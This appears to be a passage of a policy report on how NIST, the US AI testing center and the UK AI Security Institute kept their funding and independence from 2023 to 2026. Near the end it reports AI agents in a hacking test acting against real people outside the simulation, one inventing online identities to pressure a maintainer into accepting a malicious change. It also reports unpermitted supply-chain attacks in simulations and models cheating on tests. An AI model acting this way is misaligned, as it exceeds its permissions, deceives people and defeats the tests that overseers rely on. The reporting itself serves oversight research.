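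The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST also runs, would go out of date within days. When someone discloses a software flaw, a separate program gives it an identifying number. NIST's analysts then add details such as a severity score from 0 to 10 and a list of the affected products, in a form that security software can read. Companies use these entries to find flawed software on their systems and decide what to fix first. Under the payment card industry's rules, a system generally fails an outside security scan if it has a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher.

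Users of the database, unlike users of the framework, depend on NIST having enough staff this year. Even so, heavy use has not kept the database up to date. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported in 2025 that NIST officials had been working for years to clear a backlog. The database is free for everyone, so each company can leave the lobbying to others.

The organisations most likely to lobby for NIST are those that have built something of their own on its work. The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit set up by the financial industry, maintains a version of the Cybersecurity Framework for banks and insurers. It would have to rebuild that version if the framework disappeared, and it was among the groups that defended NIST in 2025.

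### The AI Risk Management Framework

In a law enacted at the start of 2021, Congress told NIST to write a similar framework for AI. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital buying software that reads X-rays, for example, would make someone responsible for it (govern), work out who could be harmed by a wrong reading (map), test its error rates on different kinds of patients (measure), and decide whether to use, restrict or reject it (manage). In 2024 NIST added a supplement on generative AI systems, which produce text and images.

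States have begun to refer to the framework in their laws. A 2025 Texas law gives a company a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognized framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, included a defense that referred to the framework, but the legislature postponed the law before it took effect. California's governor ordered state officials in 2023 to draw on the framework when writing guidelines for buying generative AI.

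These references give lawyers a reason to recommend the framework, but they don't show how many companies follow it or whether it changes what they do. NIST does not certify users, so a company can claim to follow the framework without changing how it tests its systems. Better evidence would be a count of the contracts and audits that depend on the framework, or a comparison of companies' practices before and after they adopted it.

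Adoption of even the older Cybersecurity Framework was hard to measure. In 2020, six years after the framework's release, GAO found that most of the nine federal agencies responsible for protecting critical infrastructure had no way to determine how widely their industries had adopted it.

Users are probably less locked in to the AI framework, too. It is newer and competes with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that independent auditors can certify companies against. Since Texas accepts other recognised frameworks, a company there could switch from NIST's to one of those without losing the legal defense.

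Having users has also not kept politics out of the framework. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A company that has written the framework into its contracts may not mind these cuts if the structure stays the same. The framework has survived, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page on the agency's AI work last updated in September 2026, still lists it along with a planned version for critical infrastructure.

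### The letters of March 2025

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* reported in early 2025 that the new administration was preparing to dismiss many NIST employees. The Commerce Department initially threatened to fire up to 500, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025). On March 3 the department dismissed more than 70.

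Three days later a coalition of cybersecurity and technology groups wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The signers included the Cyber Risk Institute, the Telecommunications Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council. According to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, they praised the widespread adoption of the Cybersecurity Framework and other NIST products and urged the government to keep supporting the agency's cybersecurity work financially. They also warned that NIST could lose its best staff without steady funding.

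On March 10, eight groups sent Lutnick a second letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025). They reminded him that NIST's AI work had begun in Trump's first term, and credited the AI Risk Management Framework with strengthening American leadership through a "light-touch, non-regulatory approach". They warned that downsizing NIST would hurt the American AI industry. The groups did not say how many companies used the framework, so their letter is evidence only that they endorsed it.

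The eight groups also never mentioned the AI Safety Institute, as the US AI center was then called. Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) reported that one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had backed the institute in its own letter the week before. The others may not have cared about it, or may have thought that naming it would do harm, since the administration was moving away from President Biden's focus on AI risks.

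Neither letter can be the reason the department fired about 70 people instead of 500, because both arrived after the firings. They may have discouraged further cuts, but the budget is a better record of what happened next.

### What Congress did with the budget

The budget account that funds NIST's laboratories, which do its research and standards work, also pays for the AI center. For fiscal year 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut this account by $150 million. Congress cut it by $13.3 million, according to NIST (2026). Federal Budget IQ reports that legislators also directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research.

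| Fiscal year | Laboratories | Industry programs | Local projects chosen by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025, enacted** | $857.2 million | $212.0 million | None |
| **2026, requested** | $707.2 million | $37.0 million | None |
| **2026, enacted** | $843.9 million | $212.0 million | $663.2 million |
| **2027, requested** | $729.2 million | $37.0 million | None |
| **2027, House bill** | $725.4 million | $212.0 million | $274.6 million |

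The local projects make NIST's total misleading. In its summary of the 2026 agreement, the Senate Appropriations Committee reported $1.847 billion for the agency, about 60 percent more than in 2025. Without those projects, the total rose by about 2 percent, and the laboratories' share fell slightly.

Computing researchers had lobbied for science funding throughout this period. In March 2025, six of their organisations asked Congress to reject major research cuts, according to the Computing Research Association's *Six Leading Computing Organizations Call on Congress to Protect the Nation’s Research* (2025). The same six wrote again on January 28, 2026, joined by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and CASC (2026), one of the seven, published the letter. It thanked legislators for the budget, which Trump had signed five days earlier, so it could not have affected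 the result, though it may make them more willing to help next time. The societies, which together represent more than 310,000 people, named NIST only once, in a list of four agencies, and their detailed comments were about the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

The next budget has gone less well for the laboratories. The administration's request for 2027 would cut their account by $114.7 million while giving AI an extra $17.0 million, all of it for the AI center. In a bill reported in May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee rejected the proposed cuts to industry programs but gave the laboratories $3.8 million less than the administration had requested. It gave local projects $274.6 million, less than half of which would have kept the laboratories at their 2026 level. Each local project, like each manufacturing center, has a sponsor in Congress who can announce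 it at home, while a cybersecurity guideline used all over the country has none.

In August 2026, 88 chambers of commerce and other business groups with members in 39 states asked House appropriators to keep research funding at least level, in the Business for Federal Research Funding Coalition's *Prioritizing American Innovation in Stopgap Funding Legislation* (2026). They singled out the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and NASA. They didn't mention NIST, even though the coalition included the chambers of commerce for Boulder, Colorado, and Montgomery County, Maryland, where NIST has its two main campuses. The coalition's members mostly cared about the local jobs and graduates that research grants support, and NIST spends much less on such grants than the agencies they named.

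The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on November 12. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists a total of $1.1 billion for NIST, with no separate figure for the laboratories. If the Senate matched the House on industry programs and construction, about $800 million would remain for the laboratories and any local projects in the same account. Congress has not yet settled the final amount. A stopgap law funds the government until December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

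The influence of standards users is hard to find in these figures. Congress also protected most other civilian science in 2026. For 2027, the House committee proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by 20 percent and NIST's laboratories by 14 percent, while the Senate committee would keep the foundation close to its current level. NIST's budget has mostly followed the wider fight over science funding. The influence of NIST's users may explain why the House committee proposed a somewhat smaller cut for its laboratories than for the foundation, but many other differences between the two agencies could also explain it.

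### Would these users defend model testing?

Suppose government experts test an unreleased AI model and find that it can help people break into computer networks. They tell the developer, who fixes the problem, and neither publishes the result. A hospital that follows the AI Risk Management Framework may be safer because of this test, but it will never know. Like the patient who avoided a needless back operation because of AHCPR's research, the hospital has no reason to write to Congress about it.

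The hospital's trade association might still sign a letter, since that takes almost no effort. It is much less likely to use its limited influence to support the testing center when it also wants the same legislators to act on hospital payments or drug prices.

The vulnerability database suggests how confidential testing could gain more users. A researcher who finds a software flaw often reports it privately to the company, and the public entry appears once a fix is ready. The early secrecy protects users, and the later entry gives thousands of companies information they need. An AI testing center could likewise publish its test methods, or the general lessons of a test once the developer had fixed the problem. Buyers could then require suppliers to use those methods, and auditors could check that they had. Disclosure would be harder than with software flaws, because developers often can't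 fully remove a dangerous capability, and describing it may help people misuse it.

Without such products, the center has to rely on users valuing NIST as a whole, and there is some reason to think they do. The March 2025 letters praised the agency's staff and expertise, and cuts to any of its units could look like an attack on a trusted institution, as in the AD-X2 affair. Lutnick admired NIST's approach to cybersecurity standards and said, "We should try to have a light-touch model like that in AI" (Fortune, 2025). An AI center inside NIST can present its work as an extension of the agency's existing measurement work, which a new agency could not do.

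But NIST's reputation did not protect every unit equally when the administration planned its cuts. Lutnick praised NIST's standards, but the department still considered dismissing the AI Safety Institute's staff. The center is also small enough to close without disturbing most of NIST's users. Its $11.0 million in funding is about 1.3 percent of the laboratory account, and the Cybersecurity Framework and the vulnerability database can run without it.

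By Gates and Szakal's figures, the 2027 request would more than double the center's budget while cutting the rest of the laboratory account by about $132 million, or 16 percent. The administration promised to protect cybersecurity and measurement services, among other priorities. Keeping that promise would leave NIST's other work to absorb the cut. Companies that rely on that other work could come to see the AI center as a competitor for money, much as some legislators in 1995 opposed saving OTA at the Library of Congress's expense.

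## The US government's AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

The US AI center at NIST tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and writes guidance on how others should test them. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress has funded it since 2024 but has never passed a law establishing it.

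Companies, universities and advocacy groups sent Congress joint letters about this work in April, July and October 2024, May 2025 and April 2026. The center has outlasted the administration that created it, but Congress has not raised its yearly funding. White House officials have also taken more control over its leadership and publications.

### An institute without a law

The Commerce Department set up the institute without a vote in Congress, so a later administration could reorganise it or replace its head without one too. The institute had no power over AI companies and tested their models by agreement. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a wiki article, dates the first formal agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. The institute and its British counterpart jointly evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

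In February 2024 the institute opened a consortium of more than 200 organisations to help write its guidelines. Members had some reason to defend the institute, since it gave them a say in guidelines that their customers might later ask them to follow.

For fiscal year 2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million to establish the institute but did not guarantee any minimum.

### What the new administration kept

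The institute was in danger in the first months of President Trump's second term. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute had narrowly escaped major staff cuts and had been left out of an international AI summit in Paris. Axios expected the new name to keep the word "safety", but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without it a few days later.

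Lutnick kept the center inside NIST and made it "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems, according to NIST (2025). SSTI, a group that follows innovation policy, reported that the center would still write guidelines and sign voluntary testing agreements with developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that signed all five letters, welcomed the new focus on security and said the challenge now was giving the center enough resources and authority.

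The center's purpose has changed. According to NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, compare American models with foreign ones, and look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is closer to trade promotion than to testing.

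Some of the center's newer work could give it users inside the government. NIST lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to help evaluate AI systems when the government buys them. An agency that relies on these evaluations would notice if they stopped, but most companies that use NIST's standards would not.

### Five letters to Congress

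Three of the letters went to the appropriations committees. The July and October 2024 letters were about authorization. The July letter went to the science and commerce committees, and the October letter went to the leaders of both chambers.

The table counts a university's research center as a university. ITI and BSA are trade associations for technology and software companies.

| Letter | Request | Signers | Frontier developers | Trade associations | Universities | Safety groups, for example |
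|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **April 2024** | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI research, standards and testing | 87 | Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI | ITI, BSA, National Retail Federation, Alliance for Digital Innovation | 10, including MIT and Johns Hopkins | Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute, Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| **July 2024** | A law authorizing the institute | 48 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Included ITI, BSA and the National Retail Federation | 5, including Carnegie Mellon and Drexel | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Future of Life Institute, FAR AI |
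| **October 2024** | Passage of that law, with funding, before the end of the year | 65 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Included ITI, BSA, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association | 4, including Carnegie Mellon and Drexel | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Center for AI Policy, FAR AI |
| **May 2025** | The same $47.7 million | 24 | Anthropic | None | Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley | Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Policy, FAR AI |
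| **April 2026** | More than the 2026 funding for NIST and the center, with no figure | 26 | None | Software & Information Industry Association, Alliance for Digital Innovation | Carnegie Mellon, Duquesne, UC Berkeley | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Alliance for Secure AI, FAR AI |

The number of frontier developers signing these letters peaked in October 2024 and had fallen to zero by April 2026. xAI, another large developer, signed none of them. The October 2024 letter also had the widest support from the rest of industry, including the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Micron and the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

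The April 2024 and May 2025 letters are the easiest to compare because they contain requests for the same sum in nearly the same words. Only 19 of the first letter's 87 signers also signed the second, counting two that had changed their name or signed through a sister organisation. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and all four trade associations that signed the first letter did not sign the second.

Companies may have been reluctant to defend something associated with President Biden, particularly since the $47.7 million came from his last budget request. The organisers may also have approached fewer companies, or the companies may have preferred to lobby on their own. Companies that didn't sign did not necessarily oppose the center. OpenAI signed neither of the last two letters but publicly called for a stronger center in June 2026.

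Signers of the July 2024 letter argued that the institute would particularly help businesses that wanted to use AI but lacked the expertise to design their own tests. These businesses could have become a large clientele, but hardly any signed. Although the National Retail Federation signed on behalf of its members, most of the companies on the letter were technology companies.

### What Congress gave

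By October 2024, committees in the House and Senate had approved bills to authorize the institute, each led by a Republican and a Democrat. The signers of the October letter asked congressional leaders to combine them and pass the result before the end of the year. Congress passed neither bill, even though six of the largest AI developers had signed the letter.

Congress did not grant the $47.7 million request either. In March 2025 it extended the previous year's budget to the end of September, which kept the center's ceiling at $10 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress again provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, although the budget figures that Gates and Szakal compiled put the center's funding at $11 million. Since 2024 inflation has reduced what that money can buy, while the models the center has to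 test have become much more capable.

The center also has a $10 million loan from a government fund for modernising technology. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* spreads the loan over two years and puts the center's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million. About a third of that is borrowed, so Congress would have to provide more money to keep the center at that size once the loan runs out.

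In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also proposed, then withdrew, an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire.

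According to Transformer, the figure was low because a rule kept the bill within a $20 million ceiling set by House appropriators. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, wanted more money for the center but did not want to endanger the bill. As a result, the committee approved less than the $28 million the administration had requested for the center for 2027. Even if the bill passed, appropriators could keep giving the center $10 million.

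Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a more ambitious bill called the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million, move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private organizations to audit AI models. It would also override many state AI laws. According to Transformer, most Democrats thought the override was too broad, and their objections left the draft with almost no chance in the current Congress. The committee's smaller bill provides only for a study of moving the center out of NIST.

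As of early December 2026, the smaller bill is not known to have advanced past the June committee vote. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The center's 2027 budget is also unsettled. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST as a way to make the country more competitive, but that does not commit anyone to funding the center. Until Congress passes a final bill, the center depends on the stopgap law that expires on December 11.

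### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center, but replaced him within days. The department said it decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring process (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Transformer reported that the White House removed him on his fourth day, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also blamed his ties to the company.

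The center needs people who understand frontier models, and many such people have worked for a frontier developer. If a president can veto candidates because of a quarrel with their former employer, the center has fewer people to choose from.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, director of NIST since June 30, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in early November.

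Fall's position had been weak even while he held it. In June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, officials briefed Fall on what the models could do, and the center appears to have tested one of them just beforehand. But according to Transformer, a group of senior officials and business leaders with access to the president made the decision, and the center's tests had little influence on it. Neither the government nor the developers are legally required to follow the center's advice.

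### The halt in publishing

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, administration officials told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed, though it could still test models and share the results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* story, describes this as a pause while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

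The executive order, signed on June 2, also directed the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Some officials thought this duplicated the center's work. Kaufman found that programs often outlive the agencies that ran them, but the center stayed open while part of its work began to move to other agencies.

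Members of both parties objected to the halt. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the center publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that the center's reports had warned American companies about security flaws in Chinese models, and that published findings help other researchers.

In August five Senate Democrats complained about the administration's "opaque" standards for judging AI models (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Nine days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the missing web page and the blocked reports. He also complained that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's own AI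 Action Plan required it to study them.

The halt was only partial. On July 17 the center released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and found it harder to trick into misbehaving than other Chinese models of the same type (NIST, 2026). That month the center and the UK institute also published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In their tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

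In October the center issued guidance with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take.

Later that month the AI company Scale published DualChem, a test of the chemistry risks that models pose, which it had developed with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November the center asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help a model gives someone, for example in making a weapon, beyond what they could manage without it.

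After June, the center could publish guidance on testing methods and some findings about Chinese models, but the public still learns little about what the center finds in American models. Developers could report those findings, but Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their newest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the center.

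Some of this secrecy is defensible, because a detailed report on how a model can help with a cyberattack could also help an attacker, and the center could give its findings to the developer privately. But that risk does not justify stopping every report on American models, since the center could publish a general conclusion without the dangerous details. The center also lost a way to gain supporters outside the government when the reports stopped.

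### Reporting to the White House

In the autumn, the center took its third name after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes that order and a new task force to coordinate federal AI policy. The new name changed little at the center, and its listed duties still involve voluntary agreements and unclassified tests.

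A change in whom the center answers to could matter more. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

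The story relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. An informal arrangement like this may also leave Congress no public order to examine. But the story is plausible, because White House officials had already helped remove one director and stop the reports.

### What the supporters secured

The center's supporters have preserved a government team that can test frontier models and would be hard to rebuild. Transformer reported that the center has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. The supporters have not secured a law or a larger appropriation, or protected the center's freedom to publish.

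An authorizing law would make the center harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it might not have prevented the troubles of 2026. A president can still choose a director or delay a report unless the law says otherwise. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership has been authorized by law since 1988, yet the Commerce Department could still withhold its centers' funding. To protect the AI center's independence, Congress would need to add specific rules, such as a fixed term for the director or a deadline for publishing results.

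### Did the letters save it?

The timing of the letters makes it hard to credit them with the center's survival. Congress had already provided the first $10 million when the April 2024 signers wrote. The three largest letters all came before Trump took office, and the next went out in May 2025, after the center had escaped the major staff cuts early that year. Other groups sent letters about NIST in March, but these also came after the first firings.

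A larger coalition also did not bring better results. In October 2024, 65 organisations, including six frontier developers, asked for a law and did not get one. In April 2026 only 26 signed, none of them a frontier developer, yet two months later a House committee unanimously approved a bill to double the center's funding. The administration had also asked to more than double the center's budget. Concern about what the newest models could do is a likelier reason for this interest than support from a smaller coalition.

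The center also had the advantage of being cheap, and Axios reported that both parties considered it important. The administration wanted someone to test Chinese models, which NIST's staff could already do. The 2025 stopgap law also renewed the center's $10 million along with the rest of the government's budget, so nobody had to win a separate vote for it.

The letters may still have helped. The 2024 signatures showed the next administration that large companies wanted a government testing body, and Lutnick later described the center as industry's point of contact. But many of the same companies could also speak to officials privately, so it is hard to separate the letters' effect from the effect of private meetings. Better evidence would be an internal record of someone deciding to spare the center because of its supporters, or a comparison with a similar office that had no letters of support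 and closed.

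## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has several times as much money as the US AI center, although hardly anyone outside government has lobbied for it in public. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in November 2023, the month Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit. It tests advanced AI models, often before their release, and advises ministers on the risks. No law established it, and it has no power over AI companies.

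### Three prime ministers

In May 2024, shortly before a general election, a committee of MPs praised the institute's staff and urged the next government to "empower" it to keep recruiting, Research Professional News reported. Labour won the election and kept the institute. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the new government also planned to give the institute a basis in law. Two years later, it still has not done so. In July 2025, when an MP asked about statutory powers for the institute, the minister restated the government's view that existing regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

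Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to MPs, Kyle (2025) explained that "security" better described its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The change was smaller than it sounded, because the institute still studies whether AI systems behave as intended and whether people can control them.

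Losing its department was potentially more serious. The institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Andy Burnham broke up in July 2026, a day after becoming prime minister. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that most of DSIT would join the business department. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. The institute probably went there too, because the AI minister now writes to MPs from the Cabinet Office (Narayan, 2026), which also announced the institute's new vice-chair in September.

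The institute kept its funding after the reorganisation. On a web page written before the change, the AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million a year, more than six times the US center's $11 million, and its technical staff at more than 100. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised it another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, for example, that would raise its yearly budget by about 60 percent.

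### Who uses its work

Ministers are the institute's most visible users. On November 29, 2026, the institute wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to the Straits Times article *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day and used it to call for an international agreement. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), Burnham credits Sunak, a political opponent, with founding the institute and calls it "a global asset".

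Security officials and regulators use the institute's findings too. The institute has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, cites its evaluations to explain why officials are trying out frontier models for defending government networks. A minister told Parliament in evidence that the institute and Ofcom, the communications regulator, were in regular contact.

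Developers get expert testing from a team that the government calls the largest of any state-backed AI body. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. It also tests developers' internal monitoring systems. A developer can fix a flaw before customers or attackers find it, and can mention the government's tests when it releases the model.

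The institute also pays outside researchers. Its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as intended, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026. By then the institute and its partners had put £27 million into it. Other countries' institutes get shared research and free software. Several use Inspect, the UK institute's open-source program for testing AI models. In 2026 the UK institute agreed to work more closely with Australia and Germany.

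None of these outside groups seems to have campaigned publicly for the institute's budget. No developers, grant holders or foreign institutes are known to have written a British equivalent of the five letters to Congress about the US center. The clearest public support has come from ministers, who provide the money, and from MPs. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) described the institute's work as "invaluable" and called for its access to talent to be protected and strengthened.

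The institute's beneficiaries may have had no reason to speak up, since no government has threatened its budget. Developers can also talk to ministers in private. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before he appeared in front of MPs, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Any comments they made to him about the institute are not public.

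Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set the standards that British AI-testing firms must meet to win government contracts, and to develop Inspect into the industry's standard tool. This role could give the institute a larger business clientele. Firms that had trained their staff on Inspect would have a reason to want the government to maintain it. But Inspect is open source, so these firms, like users of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, could keep using the existing version if the institute closed.

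### What developers have agreed to

The institute and Google DeepMind expanded their research agreement in December 2025. The institute also has a research agreement with Microsoft, dating from May 2026, that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and it works with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute says these relationships let it see models before release and give it a privileged view of how companies develop them.

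This access has grown since 2023. In the May 2024 report, MPs expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get developers' future models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release.

But all of this access is voluntary, and the institute lost some of it that September. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the request. Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to the institute. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted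 this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The White House dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first news of the request and the reversal. The interruption was short, but a developer can release a model in less time, and a pre-release test is most useful while the developer can still change the model.

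The institute's money and support from ministers could not prevent this, because the request came from another country's government. MPs on the business committee now list the lack of a legal power to demand models as one of ten gaps in British AI safety policy. Such a power would help less against the White House than against a reluctant company, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Britain could refuse to let a company sell an untested model in the UK, but a developer under pressure from Washington might give up British customers for a while.

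### Findings that developers would not welcome

The institute publishes unflattering results and names the models. On September 28, 2026, four days after Politico broke the news of the White House request, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks without permission in simulations, and had done so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The institute may have scheduled the report long before, but it did not hold it back while its access to OpenAI's next model was in doubt.

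Another report embarrassed the institute and two developers. During a routine test of hacking skills, AI agents began acting against real people and organisations outside the simulated network. The institute ran seven models 122 times and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread over 10 runs. According to DataCentreNews UK, 17 of these actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project, then invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. It published a technical account, tightened its security and later examined why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

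Other reports from 2026 deal with problems shared across the industry. In May the AI Security Institute examined how well people can oversee today's AI systems, and how that oversight could weaken as the systems improve. In July it reported finding cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking skills. A developer has less reason to resent these findings than a report about its own newest model.

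These examples show that the institute can publish criticism and keep working with the companies it criticises. Outsiders can't tell how often it stays silent, because they don't know what it found and left out. It also hasn't had to publish much that contradicts its own government. Burnham asked it to publish its November letter, which supported a policy he was about to announce. A harder test would be whether it published a finding that a model was unsafe when ministers wanted to use that model in public services.

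### Why ministers matter more than MPs

In Britain the party with a majority in the House of Commons normally forms the government, so the ministers who propose spending normally have the votes to approve it. The Treasury usually sets departments' budgets for several years at a time. MPs still vote on the money every year, but they can't add to what ministers request.

| | US AI center | UK institute |
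|---|---|---|
| **More money** | Both chambers of Congress must agree, usually every year, and the president must sign | Ministers agree it with the Treasury, and their majority approves it |
| **A basis in law** | A bill must pass both chambers, often with votes from both parties | The government can normally pass its own bill |
| **Reorganisation** | The administration can do it, but Congress can fight back through the budget | The prime minister can do it, and MPs have little way to stop it |

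This makes it easier to secure funding in response to alarm about AI. The US center is still waiting for Congress to decide on the larger budget the Trump administration requested. The British Treasury announced its £120 million in late October and included it in a Budget the following week. The British government may also have been more willing to spend, so procedure may not explain the whole difference.

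The closure of DSIT shows how little chance the clients of a British government body can have to defend it. Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, dates the first press report of the plan to July 17 and the closure to July 21. University heads objected, and the president of the Royal Society, Britain's national science academy, worried that science would become a secondary concern in the new business department. *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt* (Ingham, 2026), published the day before the closure, described opposition from technology companies, which had valued dealing with a single department. The department's clients were divided, though, because two former science ministers and the Russell Group of leading universities supported the change. If they had been united, they would still have had only four days to organise, and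 there was no vote for them to lobby against.

DSIT had a research budget of £13.9 billion and many organised clients. The institute has a small fraction of that money and fewer clients, yet it survived the same reorganisation and then got a large funding increase. It had people close to the prime minister, who were more useful than outside supporters. Ministers already knew whom to ask about the dangers of a new model. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Adam Beaumont, its interim director until 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

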